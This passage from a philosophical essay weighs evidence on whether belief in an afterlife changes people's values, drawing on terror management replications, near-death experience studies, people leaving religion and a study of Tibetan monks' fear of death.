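| Acceptance of the end of the world | She thinks it more probable, or expects it to harm people less |

The theory assumes that people keep their values in these experiments. An atheist who defends secularism more fiercely after thinking about death is staying loyal to his earlier beliefs. The experiments also last less than an hour or so, while valuing something, in Scheffler's sense, involves lasting dispositions. If the essay made a student more hopeful that day, this is little evidence of what she will value in ten years.

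### Whether the effects are real

Many psychologists now doubt even the basic finding that thinking about death makes people defend their worldview. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) tested 2,220 people in 21 laboratories to learn whether replications work better with help from the scientists who ran the first experiment. The effect didn't appear with or without their help, so the study couldn't answer that question. The overall effect in the final analysis was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) reanalysed the data with different inclusion rules and starting assumptions, and most versions gave evidence against the effect. *Not so terrifying after all?* reports another set of failed replications.

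The most thorough review is *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), in which Chen and colleagues examined between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. Because journals tend to publish successes, Chen and colleagues applied several statistical methods that correct for unpublished failures, and these often gave conflicting results. They conclude that some of the studies detected a real effect, but that most had too few participants and many individual findings may be spurious. They advise anyone planning a replication to expect a correlation of about 0.18. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) is harsher and says that the review may finally discredit terror management theory.

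With a correlation of 0.18, a randomly chosen person who had thought about death would be more defensive than a randomly chosen person who had not about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A researcher needs about 240 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between two groups. The Kent experiment had 80 people in four groups and tested for a more complicated pattern. The fall in hope it found among students with low self-esteem was about three times as large as the effect that Chen and colleagues recommend assuming. Small studies that reach statistical significance often exaggerate an effect, so the afterlife essay's true influence is probably much weaker than reported, if it has any.

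One part of the theory has good experimental support. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran an experiment in 22 laboratories in 11 countries with 3,447 people. Participants wrote about their own death or about dental pain, and then made words out of letters or filled in fragments such as "COFF _ _", which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who wrote about death produced more death-related words, especially if they did the task immediately. So writing about death does put it in people's minds for a while, but this doesn't show that it changes how they see their country or what they want from life.

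People's feelings about death may also influence what they believe about it. In *Coping with mortality salience*, an experiment with 140 people in China, those who had thought about death expressed more belief in reincarnation than the others did (averages of 3.73 and 3.10). The sample was small, so the effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to quite large. Still, if Anna was frightened when she assessed her evidence, she should check whether it justifies 90%.

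### After a brush with death

Reading an essay in a laboratory is not much like receiving Anna's news. Near-death experiences are a closer match, because many people come away from them convinced that they have seen what follows death, and they have the rest of their lives to change. *Which near death experience features are associated with reduced fear of death* (2022), by Pehlivanova and colleagues, looks at which parts of the experience go with being less afraid. This matters because a person might lose her fear either because she now believes she will survive death or because she remembers feeling peaceful when she nearly died.

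To find out whether a near-death experience changes people, researchers need to compare those who had one with others who came equally close to death. People who recover from a serious illness or accident often say that they have new priorities and value their relationships more, even without such an experience. The cardiologist Pim van Lommel and colleagues published a comparison of this kind from the Netherlands in *The Lancet* in 2001. Of 344 patients resuscitated after a cardiac arrest, 62 reported a near-death experience. Two years later, the researchers interviewed 35 patients who had reported one and 39 who had not. The first group had become less afraid of death and more inclined to believe in an afterlife. They also reported larger changes of other kinds, such as becoming more accepting of other people and more involved with their families.

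This is better evidence about values than a change in defensiveness. But the patients were describing their own changes from memory, and a person who believes that something wonderful happened to her may say she changed for the better even if she didn't. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of believing in an afterlife from the effect of the experience that produced the belief. A patient who became kinder after feeling surrounded by love might have done so even if she had concluded, like Ayer, that her brain caused the experience. Anna could learn of an afterlife from old records without having any such feeling.

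The changes people report after near-death experiences are also mostly changes of emphasis. A man who comes home from hospital determined to spend more time with the family he neglected for his job may have loved them all along. Such experiences may sometimes give people wholly new values, but the reports more often fit the idea that people have rediscovered what they cared about.

### Losing the belief

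People who leave a religion undergo the opposite change from Anna's. Many of them used to expect a reward after death and no longer do, so they have actually been in the situation she imagined when she asked what she would do if her evidence turned out to be a forgery.

In *Religious Residue* (2021), the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues compared currently religious, formerly religious and never religious people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. On a range of attitudes and behaviour, formerly religious people tended to fall between the other two groups. The researchers use the word "residue" for what persists after people leave religion. They also analysed data from more than 31,000 people in New Zealand and found that those who left religion remained relatively likely to volunteer.

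Someone who keeps volunteering at a food bank after losing her faith has probably come to care about the people she helps, even if she started for another reason. This offers some reassurance to anyone who shares Kant's fear that nobody would act from duty if they were certain of reward. But habit and friendship can also keep people volunteering. Leaving a religion is also a much bigger change than giving up belief in an afterlife, and some people who leave keep that belief. People who leave have often disagreed with their church's values for years, so a change in their values may have caused the change in belief.

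If values outlast the beliefs that supported them, Anna may take a long time to change even in ways she thinks justified. She has spent forty years believing that death was the end. She may go on hurrying to finish things, and feeling that each summer with her children is one of a small number, long after she has worked out that she no longer has reason to.

### The monks who feared death

Buddhist teachers have long said, much as Parfit did, that death seems less bad to someone who gives up the idea of a lasting self. Shaun Nichols and colleagues tested this in *Death and the Self* (2018) by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monks with lay Buddhists in Tibetan and Bhutanese communities, Hindus and Westerners. The monks denied more firmly than any other group that the same self continues through life, but they were also the most afraid of death, and specifically of the self coming to an end. They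 were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that somebody else could live longer. The researchers had expected the monks to be less afraid of death and more generous.

Since these monks also believe in rebirth, they accepted both that something continues after death and that it isn't a lasting self. Neither belief had removed their fear of death. Perhaps they think about death more than other people do, as part of their training, or perhaps people who fear death are more likely to become monks. The study compared groups at one time, so it can't rule out these explanations or show what the monks would have felt without their beliefs. It does count against the assumption that a person who sincerely accepts a view of the self will come to feel as that view implies she should.

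It also fits the distinction between desiring and valuing. A monk may desperately want his self to continue while believing the desire is a mistake and regretting it. On Scheffler's account, he would not fully value his own continuation, however frightened he was. A questionnaire about fear detects the desire more easily than the judgment that it is a mistake.

### Predicting a change and justifying one

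Anna can use this research, with caution, to predict how the news might affect her. She may keep most of her values out of habit at first, and her fear of death may not fall in proportion to the probability that death is final. If the studies of soul belief are right, she may also worry less about what happens to the earth after she dies.

She can't infer from such a prediction that the change would be right. If the monks are correct that no lasting self exists, their fear is a mistake by their own standards, even if every monk shares it. If they are wrong, their fear might be more sensible than their doctrine. She can't find out which is true by counting frightened monks. The contentment of people who have had near-death experiences doesn't settle the question either, because they judge their new values by those same values, as the hearers of the Sirens' song did in Paul's story.

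Cohen's argument about principles supports the same conclusion. Suppose Anna learns that nine out of ten people who become convinced of an afterlife lose interest in preventing climate change. This gives her a reason to lose interest only if she also accepts some principle, such as that she ought to want what most people in her position come to want, and she has no reason to accept that one. She would do better to ask why they lost interest. If they learned that everyone who drowned in the floods would be better off, she would have to weigh that, as she weighed the argument about killing. If they felt calmer about death and stopped paying attention, they learned nothing about the value of the earth, and she would do well to keep paying attention to the floods.
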